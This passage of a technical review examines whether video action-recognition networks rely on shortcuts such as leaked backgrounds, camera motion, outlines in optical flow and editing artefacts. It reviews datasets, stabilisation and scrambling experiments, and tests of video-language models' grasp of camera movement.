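The check also failed to detect a flaw in the UCF101 clips, which showed the largest drop of all. Their masks were rectangles around each person that included some of the original scene. Fioresi and colleagues show a SCUBA clip of a skier who is still surrounded by snow. They redrew the masks to follow the body and examined every clip by hand. Swin-T's accuracy on SCUBA was 42.31% with the rectangles and 18.78% with the new masks in their run. StillMix's accuracy went from 58.22% to 24.68%. Leaked scenery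 may not explain all of the difference, since a tighter outline may also cut away equipment that belongs to the action.

HAT has a better control for the editing. One set of its clips pastes each person into the background of another clip of the same class, so a golfer moves from one golf course to another. The edges are just as artificial, but the scene still matches the action. Any loss of accuracy on these clips is due to the editing, and the further loss when the background comes from a different class is due to the conflict between scene and action. SCUBA has no such baseline, so its drop of 32 points on Kinetics is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of changing the background.

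The strangeness of the edited videos also doesn't easily explain the direction of the errors. If the editing merely confused a model, there would be no particular reason for its wrong answers to match the class that supplied the background. Among 400 classes, a random guess would match that class 0.25% of the time, and Chung and colleagues found a match 29.5% of the time. This shows that models use the background, but not that they rely on it more than on the person, because the editing leaves the person with rough edges and no equipment while keeping the background mostly intact.

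Unedited clips avoid the problem. *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition* (2022) introduced ARAS, a set of real videos of Kinetics actions in rare scenes. Swin-T scored 60.17% on it, about 14 points below its result on normal clips. That drop is less than half the one on SCUBA, but the two sets contain different clips, and a rare scene may still hold some useful clues. Comparing training methods is more revealing. FAME raised Swin-T's accuracy by seven points on the SCUBA version of Kinetics but by only 0.2 on ARAS. FAME trains on pasted clips, so part of its gain on SCUBA may come from familiarity with pasting. StillMix raised accuracy by 2.4 points on SCUBA and 2.3 on ARAS. These are single training runs, so small differences mean little, but FAME's two gains differ enough that a gain on edited clips alone is unconvincing.

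SCUBA also removes any camera motion from the background, and none of these controls isolates that change. Its new background is a still picture, so if the camera panned in the original clip, the scenery no longer moves behind the golfer, and the flow field would be empty everywhere except on her body. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the missing pan rather than the missing grass. HAT's backgrounds keep moving, but with the camera motion of a different clip, which doesn't match how the pasted person moves across the frame.

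## Tests for reliance on camera motion and editing artefacts

If camera operators pan more often for golf than for other actions, the motion stream could use panning to predict golf. This depends partly on how much camera motion remains in the processed optical flow.

### Subtracting the mean flow

To a first approximation, the displacement at each point is the sum of a part due to the camera and a part due to moving objects:

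$$\mathbf{d}(x,y) = \mathbf{d}_{\text{cam}}(x,y) + \mathbf{d}_{\text{obj}}(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are measured from the centre of the frame. On the grass, $\mathbf{d}_{\text{obj}}$ is zero.

The 2014 two-stream network subtracted the mean displacement from each flow field. Suppose a leftward pan shifts the whole picture 6 pixels to the right between two frames, while a golfer's arms and club, which cover 5% of the frame, move 20 pixels to the left relative to the background. The mean horizontal displacement is then $6 - 0.05 \times 20 = 5$ pixels. Subtracting it leaves the background with a displacement of 1 pixel and the arms and club with −19, which removes most of the pan and makes the swing stand out.

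A zoom behaves differently. If the picture grows by a fraction $s$ between two frames, each point moves away from the centre in proportion to its distance from it:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{cam}}(x,y) = s\,(x,y).$$

With $s = 0.01$, a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre moves 1 pixel right, and a point 100 pixels to the left moves 1 pixel left. These displacements cancel over the whole frame, so the mean is about zero and subtracting it has almost no effect. A motion stream with this preprocessing therefore receives little information about pans but nearly all the information about centred zooms.

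If a clip has black bars at its edge, subtracting the mean flow can fail to remove the pan. Suppose the bars cover 20% of the frame and have no flow. The same 6-pixel pan then has a mean of 4.8 pixels, ignoring the golfer. Subtracting that mean leaves 1.2 pixels on the scenery and −4.8 in the bars, so the flow in the bars now indicates the speed and direction of the pan.

### Fitting a homography

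A homography is the change in an image when a camera views a flat surface from a new position. It is a 3 × 3 matrix $H$ that carries each point $(x,y)$ to a new point $(x',y')$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \sim H \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
H_{\text{pan}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
H_{\text{zoom}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

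The symbol $\sim$ means the two sides are equal once the right-hand side is divided by its third entry. The two matrices reproduce the pan and the zoom above.

To stabilise a clip, a program matches points between consecutive frames and estimates the homography $H$ that fits most of the matches. The usual method, RANSAC, fits $H$ to many small random samples of matches and keeps the one that fits the most matches overall. Most matches lie on the scenery, so the golfer's arms have little influence on $H$. The program then either warps the second frame to align with the first or uses $H$ to predict the displacement caused by the camera and subtracts it from the flow. In the example, this removes both the pan and the zoom from the grass.

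Real scenes are rarely flat, though. *CamFlow+* (2026), which proposes a more flexible way to estimate camera motion, notes that homographies work well for planar scenes or a camera that only rotates, but work poorly when the camera changes position and the scene has depth. This is because of parallax, which makes nearby objects shift more than distant ones when the camera moves sideways. An object at distance $Z$ shifts by $fb/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the distance the camera moves. If $f$ is 500 and the camera moves 5 centimetres, a golfer 5 metres away shifts by 5 pixels and the trees 50 metres away by half a pixel. A homography fitted to the trees leaves 4.5 pixels of movement on the golfer even if she is standing still.

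If a person fills most of the frame, the best-fitting homography may follow the person, and subtracting it can also remove part of the action. Stabilised footage can therefore contain leftover camera motion and lack some of the real movement at the same time.

### A network that predicted playback direction

Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) ran the most detailed experiment on these cues in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*. They trained a network to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, rather than to classify actions. Its only input was optical flow. They fed it every clip in both directions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

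Wei and colleagues first tested the design on simulated billiards, where they controlled every cue. In an extended account of the work, they report 97% accuracy on games in which friction slowed the balls and 95% on games in which the balls lost energy in collisions. When neither happened, accuracy was 50%. This is the correct result, because nothing in such a game distinguishes forwards from backwards. It suggests that the network and the flow calculation do not add a direction cue.

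The network reached 98% on UCF101, which is suspiciously high because many everyday movements look much the same in reverse. Wei and colleagues examined three features of the footage that could reveal the playback direction: black framing, camera motion and video compression.

About 46% of the clips had black bars along the edges. Compression leaves faint brightness values in these bars that change over time in a pattern that looks different in reverse, and the flow algorithm turns these changes into displacements. When Wei and colleagues set the bars to pure black, then trained and tested the network again, accuracy fell from 98% to 90%. If the whole loss came from the clips with bars, accuracy on those clips fell by about 17 percentage points.

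The evidence about camera motion came from examining the network's features after the bars were removed. Wei and colleagues took the 1,000 test clips with the most confident predictions and used the k-means algorithm to group them into 20 clusters by the similarity of the features passed to the network's final layer. Separately, they fitted homographies to estimate how far the camera had moved or zoomed in each clip. Some clusters contained clips with consistently large vertical movement, such as downward tilts, and others contained clips with strong zooms in.

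These movements can reveal playback direction because camera operators favour some over others. If they zoom in more often than out, a clip in which the picture steadily shrinks is probably playing backwards. The network learned features that grouped the clips by camera movement, although it was trained only on playback direction and had no labels for camera movement.

About 73% of UCF101 clips had significant camera motion. To measure its effect, Wei and colleagues used a subset of clips that they could stabilise well. Accuracy on the subset was 88% before stabilisation and 75% after.

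Wei and colleagues tested compression on different footage. Common codecs such as H.264 store many frames as changes from other frames, typically earlier ones, which could leave traces of the direction of time. The researchers collected 16,900 shots from Vimeo that had never been through such a codec, removed the bars, stabilised the shots, and made two compressed copies of each, one encoded forwards and one backwards. They then trained on each of the three versions and tested on all three. The table shows the results of the three experiments that used the same version for training and testing.

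| Change | Clips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars set to pure black | UCF101 | 98% | 90% |
| Camera motion stabilised | UCF101 clips that stabilise well | 88% | 75% |
| Forward H.264 compression added | Vimeo shots | 59.1% | 58.9% |
| Backward H.264 compression added | Vimeo shots | 59.1% | 58.8% |

In the most telling compression test, the network was trained on forward-encoded clips and tested on backward-encoded ones. If it relied on traces of the codec, it would get the direction wrong and its accuracy should fall, perhaps below 50%. Its accuracy was 58.8%, which is good evidence that it did not use the direction of H.264 encoding, at least with flow as its input. Colour frames might preserve traces that flow does not. Compression did cause a different problem, because it left the faint brightness in the black bars.

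### How far the stabilisation result goes

Some of the 13-point loss after stabilisation could have causes other than reliance on camera motion. Aligning the frames shifts their edges, which must then be cropped or left with blank borders, and resampling the pixels blurs fine detail. Either effect could lower accuracy even if the camera cue were unchanged. A useful control would crop and resample the frames by the same amount without aligning them.

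Stabilisation may also remove real evidence. Falling water shows which way time is running, and it was one of the patterns that Wei and colleagues later found in a network trained on cleaned footage. But when water fills most of the frame, a stabilisation program can treat its movement as a camera tilt and remove it. This would make the 13 points an overestimate. Parallax has the opposite effect, because any camera motion that remains after stabilisation can still help the network.

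The result also applies only to clips that stabilise well. When Wei and colleagues prepared larger datasets by removing bars and stabilising the footage, about 58,000 of some 266,000 Kinetics clips remained. These probably underrepresent footage from a camera moving through a deep scene, where camera motion is hardest to remove.

The clustering partly makes up for these weaknesses. Stabilisation changes many things in a clip at once, while the clusters isolate tilts and zooms and are based on features from just before the final prediction. But clustering alone only shows an association. Clips with a downward tilt may also share a subject, such as people jumping into water, and the network might have used the subject instead. Breaking down the loss of accuracy by cluster would help, because if the network relied on tilts and zooms, stabilisation should reduce accuracy most in those clusters.

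Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show that an action classifier relies on camera motion. Zooming in helps to predict playback direction if it is common across all kinds of footage, but camera motion helps to predict an action only if it differs between actions. If operators pan equally often for golf and hockey, the pan does not help to tell them apart, however much of the flow field it fills. The 73% figure covers all classes together, so it does not show whether camera motion differs between them. One could test this by computing representation bias with the camera's estimated path as the only feature, as Li, Li and Vasconcelos did with scenes and objects.

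Wei and colleagues later trained their network on actions to test whether learning playback direction was a useful first step. Accuracy on the first split of UCF101 was 86.3% when the network had first learned playback direction from cleaned UCF101 clips, compared with 84.1% when it started from ImageNet weights. The features were clearly useful for recognising actions, but training on action labels could have introduced new camera shortcuts that accuracy on UCF101 would not reveal.

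### Evidence from action labels

Kuehne et al. (2011), in *HMDB*, used the HMDB51 action dataset to examine how well two older recognition systems performed under conditions such as camera motion, viewpoint and occlusion. Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page offers a version with the frames aligned to reduce camera motion. It has the same clips and classes as the original, so an auditor could run the same trained two-stream model on both.

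Comparing clips filmed by moving cameras with clips filmed by still ones would be less informative. The mix of actions differs between the two groups, and lower accuracy on the moving-camera clips would suggest that the movement makes actions harder to classify. A classifier that relied on camera motion as a shortcut would instead be more accurate when the camera moves in a way that is typical of the action than when it doesn't.

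For classifiers built from hand-designed features, camera motion seems to have been mostly a nuisance. *A robust and efficient video representation for action recognition* (2015) describes a method that uses homographies to remove camera motion from optical flow. This improved the performance of histograms of flow by around 5% on Hollywood2, a set of film clips, and around 10% on HMDB51. A feature based on how flow changes from one point to the next also improved, although it was already fairly robust to camera motion, which makes sense because a uniform pan has no such changes. Performance barely changed for a feature that describes static appearance.

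If these classifiers had depended heavily on camera motion, removing it should have lowered their accuracy, because the training and test clips came from the same sources. But the averages could hide a few classes for which camera motion was useful. The classifiers were retrained on the stabilised features, so the results do not measure how much an existing classifier relies on camera motion. Neural networks may also extract cues that hand-designed histograms miss.

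*Beyond the Camera* (2020) tested a 3D ResNet with and without stabilising the videos first, and found that stabilisation did not help much. On videos with artificial camera motion, the plain network, the stabilised version and the paper's own method all had mean average precision between 13.1% and 14.1%. The paper suggests that the direction the camera points may be informative in first-person video. Stabilisation could therefore remove both a distraction and a useful cue, with little net effect.

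*A Prospective Study on Sequence-Driven Temporal Sampling and Ego-Motion Compensation* (2020) makes the opposite assumption about first-person footage, arguing that the wearer's movements can hide an action's patterns and that compensating for those movements brings out the motion of hands and objects. Which view is right probably depends on the label. A head turning towards the sink helps to identify "washing up", but head movement is unlikely to help tell "opening a jar" from "closing a jar".

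Camera motion can hinder people too. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022) asked participants to identify the action, from five options, in videos where only movement was informative. They were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary versions. The videos they most often got wrong typically had sudden, fast camera movement, such as quick pans and zooms. A network's errors on such clips could come from the difficulty of separating the camera's movement from the action's, rather than from a learned shortcut.

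The same problem affects tests that deliberately use difficult footage. *RADNet* (2022) introduced MOVE, a dataset of action videos with strong camera motion and jitter, ranked by the amount of camera motion. In *Action Recognition* (2017), three earlier methods scored between 50% and 75% on squats and rope-skipping filmed from a moving robot, while the paper's own method scored at least 93.75% on each. The paper attributes this to its method's focus on the regions where the action happens. All of these scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests about 16 clips per action. Footage from a robot also has an unusual viewpoint and setting. Separating the effect of camera motion would require recording the same performance with a fixed camera and a moving one, placed as close together as possible.

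*Finding Action Tubes* (2014) located actions in video with one network for appearance and another for motion. It lists camera motion as a factor that its experiments did not examine, despite strong evidence that camera motion affects performance.

Good performance on a dataset that requires classifiers to use movement doesn't show that they ignore camera motion. Something-Something v2 is a common choice for testing the use of movement, but its cameras don't move much. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) estimated camera movement in 5,000 of its clips and compared it with the movement in CameraBench, a collection of videos labelled by camera movement. The average movement fell between CameraBench's slow and regular-speed groups, and the average rotation was closer to the slow group, which includes static cameras. A classifier could therefore do well on Something-Something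 v2 and still rely on camera motion in sports footage.

These experiments show that camera motion changes the input, that removing it can help or make little difference, and that a flow network can learn typical patterns of camera motion when doing so helps it fit the training labels. A two-stream action classifier could plausibly do the same, but none of the experiments isolates camera motion as a shortcut in such a classifier, so this is still an inference.

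A direct test could swap camera motion between clips, much as HAT swaps backgrounds. An auditor would remove the estimated camera motion from a golf clip's flow and add camera motion from another class, such as a slow zoom from a violin-playing clip. If the classifier relies on the zoom, it should predict "playing violin" more often than before. As a control, the auditor would remove the golf clip's own camera motion and add it back, which involves the same processing but keeps the original pairing. For models that subtract the mean flow, the test should include zooms, since the subtraction would remove most of a transplanted pan before it reached the network.

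### Can video-language models name camera movements?

Video-language models can be tested in a different way, by asking them how the camera moved. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video*, worked with cinematographers to build CameraBench, which has about 3,000 internet videos and labels for around 50 kinds of movement and related properties. They turned the labels into about 10,000 yes-or-no items, pairing each question with one video for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no.

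The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of questions for which a model was right about both videos.

| Model | Correct answers | Both videos correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Tarsier-Recap-7B | 50.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 78.5 | 60.5 |

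The right-hand column is more informative because a model that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual answers right but never gets both videos right. Tarsier's results are close to this pattern, so it was probably giving the same answer for both videos in most pairs. On this stricter score, 11 of the 16 models that Lin and colleagues had not fine-tuned fell below the 25% expected by chance. All of them averaged above 50% on individual answers, some only slightly, so Lin and colleagues' description of most models as performing at or below chance is true only of the stricter score.

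Similar-looking movements were especially hard. A zoom changes the focal length and enlarges near and far objects by the same factor, while a dolly moves the camera forward and enlarges near objects more. On questions about confusable movements such as these, no model reached 56% without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning only brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 59.2%. People without film experience also confuse these movements, though Lin and colleagues found that training helped them.

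Fine-tuning helped much more on average. Training on about 1,400 separate videos raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 21 points. Its low score before training may partly reflect a lack of practice in naming camera movements, but the training may also have taught it to detect movements it had missed.

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) made artificial clips in which only the camera appeared to move. They simulated pans, tilts and zooms by sliding or enlarging a picture of a still scene, then asked eight models which of six movements each clip showed. The models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 98% for people. Longer clips, higher frame rates and stronger zooms did not help, and using proper three-dimensional scenes raised performance by only about two points.

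The scores suggest that most of the eight models could not do the task. Sethuraman and colleagues interpret the scores below 16.7% as a sign of systematic bias, but the sample of about 300 clips is too small to support this. With that many clips, guessing would usually give a score between 12% and 21%. No model scored below that range, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly above it. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

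A wrong answer about camera motion could mean that the model's visual features contain no information about it, or that the information is there but the model cannot express it in its answer. Sethuraman and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to distinguish four camera movements. The classifier's accuracy was 39.3% on features from the part that processes the video and between 32% and 38% on features from later stages, compared with 25% for chance. They concluded that the model never encodes camera motion in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

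Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, reached a somewhat different result with a more powerful classifier. Most of the models they tested scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when choosing among four descriptions of a one-second clip. But a small transformer trained on frozen features from Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder identified the exact set of camera movements in 45% of clips, where a clip could have more than one of 15 possible labels. Another version, trained to imitate a network that specialises in 3D geometry, reached 63.8% using features from the same encoder. The movements were easiest to recover from an early layer and became harder to recover in deeper ones.

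These results are compatible because a linear classifier can only weight and add features, while a transformer can compare features from different frames and infer the movement from them. The encoder therefore seems to preserve information about camera motion, but not in a form that a linear classifier can easily use. This does not show that Qwen2.5-VL uses the information when it answers questions, because the added classifier may perform steps that the model does not.

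For the same reason, a model that cannot name a pan may still make predictions that are affected by pans. A shortcut requires only a link between the visual evidence and the answer, not a link to the word "pan". Wei and colleagues' network could not name a zoom, since its only outputs were "forwards" and "backwards", but zooms still appear to have influenced its predictions. Conversely, a model could describe every camera movement correctly without using any of them to identify the action. Testing whether camera movement affects action recognition would require applying REVEAL's artificial pans and zooms to clips of people performing actions, asking the model what the person is doing, and checking whether its answer changes with the camera movement.

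## What each stream still recognises when its input is scrambled

Scrambling destroys a whole kind of information in a stream's input, such as the colours or the order of the frames, so any accuracy above chance that remains must come from other information. It is cruder than swapping the background or stabilising the camera, each of which changes one cue and leaves most of the clip alone.

Suppose a motion stream classifies 80% of test clips correctly, but only 60% with the flow fields in random order. The 20-point drop may overstate how much the stream relied on the order, because unfamiliar input can lower accuracy on its own. The 60% is more reliable, since unfamiliar input rarely raises accuracy, and it means the stream can recognise about 60% of the clips without the order. The stream may still use the order in normal clips. For example, a golf swing may be recognisable from either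 the golfer's outline or the path of her arms, and the stream might normally use both.

Scrambling only the test clips tests an existing model, while retraining on scrambled clips shows what information those clips still contain. The same is true of clips with the person removed.

### Shuffled and recoloured clips

In *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017) ran these tests on TSN, a two-stream network, using UCF101. TSN's appearance stream takes one colour frame at a time. Its motion stream takes blocks of five flow fields, computed from six consecutive frames.

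At test time, they shuffled the motion stream's input within each block in two ways. One put the five flow fields in random order. The other shuffled the six frames before computing the flow, so each field described the change between two frames that might not have been neighbours in the original video.

They also changed the colours. The stronger version converted each frame to greyscale and then mapped the grey levels to a randomly chosen colour scale, which could make a fairway purple. The milder version multiplied each colour channel by a random number between 0.3 and 1. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each stream. The appearance stream has no results for shuffling because its input is a single frame.

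| Change to the input | Appearance stream | Motion stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.43 | 86.85 |
| Flow fields shuffled | – | 78.64 |
| Frames shuffled before computing flow | – | 59.55 |
| Colours replaced | 34.23 | 84.30 |
| Colour channels rescaled | 62.65 | 85.71 |

Even with shuffled frames, the motion stream was about 60 times as accurate as guessing. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues concluded that optical flow is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on appearance. A golfer in a red shirt and a golfer in a blue one produce nearly the same flow, so the network needs fewer examples to learn the action.

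This could also explain why the appearance stream overtakes the motion stream on Kinetics. With 240,000 clips, a network trains on such varied clothing and lighting that it gains less from a motion input that leaves them out. Carreira and Zisserman suggested camera movement as the reason, and neither explanation has been tested directly.

The recolouring results are good evidence that the motion stream doesn't need natural colours, but weaker evidence that the appearance stream recognises actions by colour. A golfer on a purple fairway still has her outline and her club, and a person would easily recognise what she is doing. The appearance stream may have failed partly because its training videos didn't contain such unnatural colours.

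### How outlines get into optical flow

Suppose a golfer's arms move 4 pixels to the right between each pair of frames, in front of a still background. Every flow field has a displacement of +4 on the arms and 0 everywhere else. Shuffling these fields changes very little, because each one still gives the true speed and direction. The shuffle mostly removes changes in the movement, such as the swing speeding up, so the 78.64% result is weak evidence of whether the stream uses movement.

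Shuffling the six frames into the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 6, 4 and recomputing the flow changes the displacements on the arms to −8, +16, −12, +16 and −8, none of which matches the real movement. But the background displacement is still 0, so the arms stand out from it in every flow field. This is why shuffled flow shows the outlines of moving things.

Flow computed from shuffled frames also shows slightly more than outlines. The displacements in the example are all horizontal, so a network could still tell a sideways swing from up-and-down hammering. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues describe this shuffle as removing temporal information completely, which is slightly too strong. The 59.55% accuracy probably reflects both outlines and the axis of motion. Some of the loss in accuracy could also come from errors in the flow, because large jumps are harder to estimate than small ones.

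Another of their experiments also suggests that outlines matter. They supplied TSN with flow from six different methods and compared its accuracy with the quality of the flow. A method's average error predicted TSN's accuracy less well than its errors at the edges of moving things and on small displacements. When they tuned two flow networks to improve action recognition, the flow changed most inside the human body and along its boundary. However, accurate edges also help a network follow a limb, and six methods are a small sample for a correlation.

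*Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* measured the static content of flow by training ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, on single images from UCF101. It reached 65.6% accuracy on colour frames and 29.4% on single flow fields, with chance at about 1%. A single flow field contains the speeds at that instant as well as the outlines, so the 29.4% is not all due to shape. Still, the researchers point out that a person can recognise violin playing and knitting from pictures of the flow alone.

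A motion stream's accuracy does not show how much it relies on movement. If it labels a clip "golf swing", it may have used the arc of the club or just the silhouette of a person holding one. The silhouette is leakage, because it is information meant for the appearance stream. Agreement between the two streams is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since both may have recognised the same pose.

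Parts of the scene can also leak into the optical flow. When the camera moves sideways, parallax gives a row of trees beside the fairway an outline in the flow. The motion stream could therefore learn to recognise a golf course filmed by a moving camera, even though it has no colour information.

### Moving noise

To remove static information from the frames themselves, the same researchers built the Appearance Free Dataset, in which random noise moves the way the people and objects in a real video move. They start with a frame $R_0$ in which every pixel has a random colour. They compute the flow $F_{t-1,t}$ between each pair of neighbouring frames in the real video and use it to push the noise around:

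$$R_t = \mathrm{warp}(R_{t-1},\, F_{t-1,t}).$$

If the golfer's arms move 4 pixels to the right, so does the patch of noise at that position. Each frame alone looks like television static, but the swing becomes visible when the video plays.

The researchers move whole pixels instead of blending neighbouring ones, and they fill any gaps with values from the first noise frame. In early trials, other choices left artefacts, the worst of which revealed the edges of the person in single frames. ResNet-50 scored 1.1% on single frames of the final version, which is no better than guessing.

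Ten volunteers scored 89.8% on the noise videos, compared with 98.9% on ordinary ones. They saw 20 labelled examples of each kind before the test. The test used five actions, including lunges and push-ups, that an image network often confused with one another. The volunteers could let a clip repeat until they decided, and they usually took longer on noise.

The researchers then trained 11 existing architectures, in 12 configurations, separately on the ordinary and noise versions of all 101 classes. The table also includes E2S-X3D, a network they designed afterwards. All figures are percentages, except the drop, which is in percentage points.

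| Network | Input | Ordinary video | Noise video | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream (the 2014 design) | Frames and flow | 76.1 | 29.3 | 46.8 |
| I3D | Flow only | 54.5 | 44.4 | 10.1 |
| I3D | Frames | 67.8 | 43.3 | 24.5 |
| C2D | Frames | 77.4 | 42.6 | 34.8 |
| R(2+1)D | Frames | 68.2 | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| SlowFast, slow pathway | Frames | 73.3 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| SlowFast, fast pathway | Frames | 50.5 | 45.9 | 4.6 |
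| SlowFast, both pathways | Frames | 82.9 | 55.4 | 27.5 |
| X3D, extra small | Frames | 79.8 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| X3D, small | Frames | 80.8 | 56.9 | 23.9 |
| X3D, medium | Frames | 81.5 | 58.2 | 23.3 |
| MViT, a transformer | Frames | 82.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 |
| E2S-X3D | Frames and flow | 85.7 | 73.9 | 11.8 |

The 2014 two-stream design had the largest drop, even though one of its two streams processes motion. Its appearance stream takes a single frame, which in this dataset is pure noise, so it adds nothing useful to the combined score. SlowFast's fast pathway had the smallest drop, mainly because it already did so poorly on ordinary video.

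These networks were trained on noise clips, so the drops show how well each design can learn without static information, not how much an existing classifier relies on it. Some of the training also seems to have gone wrong. MViT identified the right action out of 101 in 39.8% of noise clips, but after further training on the five-class version it scored 22.2%, when guessing would give 20%.

The noise videos also preserve outlines across frames. No single frame shows the golfer's silhouette, but a network can recover it by comparing two. ResNet-50 reached 29.4% accuracy from one flow field, and neither R(2+1)D nor the two-stream network did better on a whole noise video, so their scores are not evidence that they followed a movement over time. Accuracy well above 29%, such as medium X3D's 58.2%, is better evidence, although the networks are too different for an exact comparison.

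E2S-X3D gives frames to one X3D network and optical flow to another, then joins their outputs in a layer that scores the classes. It reached 90.8% accuracy on the five-class noise videos, about the same as people and 19 points above the best existing network. To check whether this was due to the flow and not just the second network, the researchers gave frames to both networks. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on ordinary video and 30.7 points on noise.

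That comparison probably overstates the benefit of flow, because the control, the version with two sets of frames, seems to have trained badly. It scored about 75% on ordinary video, while a single medium X3D with the same frames scored 81.5%. Other results on flow are mixed. Flow raised the accuracy of single X3D networks on five-class noise by 7 to 20 points, but I3D did about as well with frames as with flow on all 101 classes of noise.

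Sugimoto, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *MoExDA*, object that noise videos take a lot of computation and that models trained on them are not useful on ordinary footage. They instead detect edges in each frame, which turns the video into something like a moving line drawing. This takes much less computation, but the outlines of the fairway and trees remain.

Sugimoto and colleagues compared two transformers, one trained on edges and the other on colour frames, using 50 Kinetics classes. After the person was removed from each clip, the colour model kept 83.66% of its accuracy and the edge model kept 73.43%, so most of the reliance on surroundings remained without colour and texture. They also built a two-stream model that takes both inputs. In one version, which adjusts the statistics of the colour features to match those of the edge features, the edge stream kept just below 70% of its accuracy.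 Outlines are evidently enough to recognise many scenes, which makes their presence in optical flow more of a concern.

### Which actions need the frames in order

Actions that are obvious from a still frame are a poor test of whether a stream uses movement. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues used people instead of networks to find actions that are not obvious from a still, so that the choice would not depend on a particular model's weaknesses.

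Annotators watched clips from Kinetics and Something-Something with the frames in random order. A shuffled video played normally still seems to move, because viewers connect one frame to the next. The researchers therefore showed the frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, which looked more like a slide show. For each clip, the annotators chose from a list of 5 to 15 related labels, so they had to distinguish "barbecuing" from other kinds of cooking.

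Shuffling the frames made little difference in most classes. The researchers selected classes that people recognised well in normal clips but much less often in shuffled ones, along with the classes people confused them with. This gave 50 "temporal" classes, 32 from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something. Shuffling reduced recognition of ski jumping by 73 percentage points and of sneezing by 47. Even in Something-Something, whose designers tried to stop objects from giving away the action, people could identify many classes from shuffled frames.

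The researchers then measured how much better networks did on the temporal classes than on 50 "static" ones, for which shuffling hardly affected people's recognition. Across four networks, this gap was between 1.1 and 5.2 points with colour frames and between 6.3 and 9.5 points with flow. The larger gap with flow is some evidence that motion streams use movement as well as outlines. The evidence is limited because the gap also widens when a network does badly on static classes, and flow lacks the colours and textures that would help with those. All four networks had lower overall accuracy with flow than with colour frames.

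Training on temporal classes had a clearer effect. Shuffling the test frames hurt a network trained on temporal classes much more than one trained on static classes, so the first network had learned to depend on frame order. The two networks did about equally well on new static classes, but the first did much better on new temporal ones.

Classes that people can't recognise from shuffled frames may still contain shortcuts for a network. Kobayashi and colleagues' TimeSformer kept most of its accuracy on such classes when the person was missing from the clip. People may not know, for instance, that a particular action tends to take place in front of a particular kind of wall.

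Many tests for video-language models have a similar weakness. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, tested LLaVA-OV-7B on several standard benchmarks with the video frames in normal, shuffled or reversed order. On many of these benchmarks, shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the model's accuracy only slightly or not at all.

This could be the fault of the model or of the questions. To compare benchmarks, Xue and colleagues took three of the models that were most sensitive to direction and measured how far reversing the video changed the probabilities they gave to the possible answers:

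$$\text{divergence} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{forward}} \,\|\, p_{\text{reversed}}\right).$$

A value of zero means the reversal made no difference. The measure picks up changes in confidence that don't change the chosen answer, which accuracy would miss. Questions in TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass had high values, while those in NExT-QA, TemporalBench and VITATECS had low ones. The values depend on the three models, so a low one could mean answering the question requires the order but none of the models used it.

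### Motion-only input on new datasets

If a motion stream avoids some static shortcuts, it should lose less accuracy when the scenery and clothing change. Benschop, van Gemert and colleagues tested this in *Motion representations for privacy-aware cross-domain action recognition* (2026) by training networks on Kinetics without colour frames and then moving them to other datasets. They were mainly interested in privacy, since flow hides faces and skin.

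One version of the I3D network received only flow. Another also received motion history images, greyscale pictures in which areas of recent movement appear bright and then fade over the next 25 frames. These images show rough silhouettes but don't directly record the direction of movement.

Without training on either dataset, the flow network scored 30.65% on HMDB51 and 52.2% on UCF101. An older colour network that had also trained only on Kinetics-400 scored 22.5% and 44.5%. TC-CLIP, which builds on CLIP's training on a large collection of images and text, scored 56.0% and 85.4%.

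Benschop and colleagues then trained only the networks' final layers on a few labelled examples of each class. The table compares the networks' percentage accuracy with that of R(2+1)D, a colour network also pretrained on Kinetics.

| Test set | Examples per class | Colour frames | Flow | Flow and motion history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 8 | 40.30 | 48.11 | 49.26 |
| HMDB51 | 16 | 49.70 | 50.23 | 52.28 |
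| UCF101 | 8 | 71.72 | 77.63 | 79.85 |
| UCF101 | 16 | 81.28 | 81.13 | 83.67 |
| Something-Something v2 | 8 | 2.87 | 5.39 | 4.17 |
| Something-Something v2 | 16 | 4.58 | 6.61 | 5.73 |

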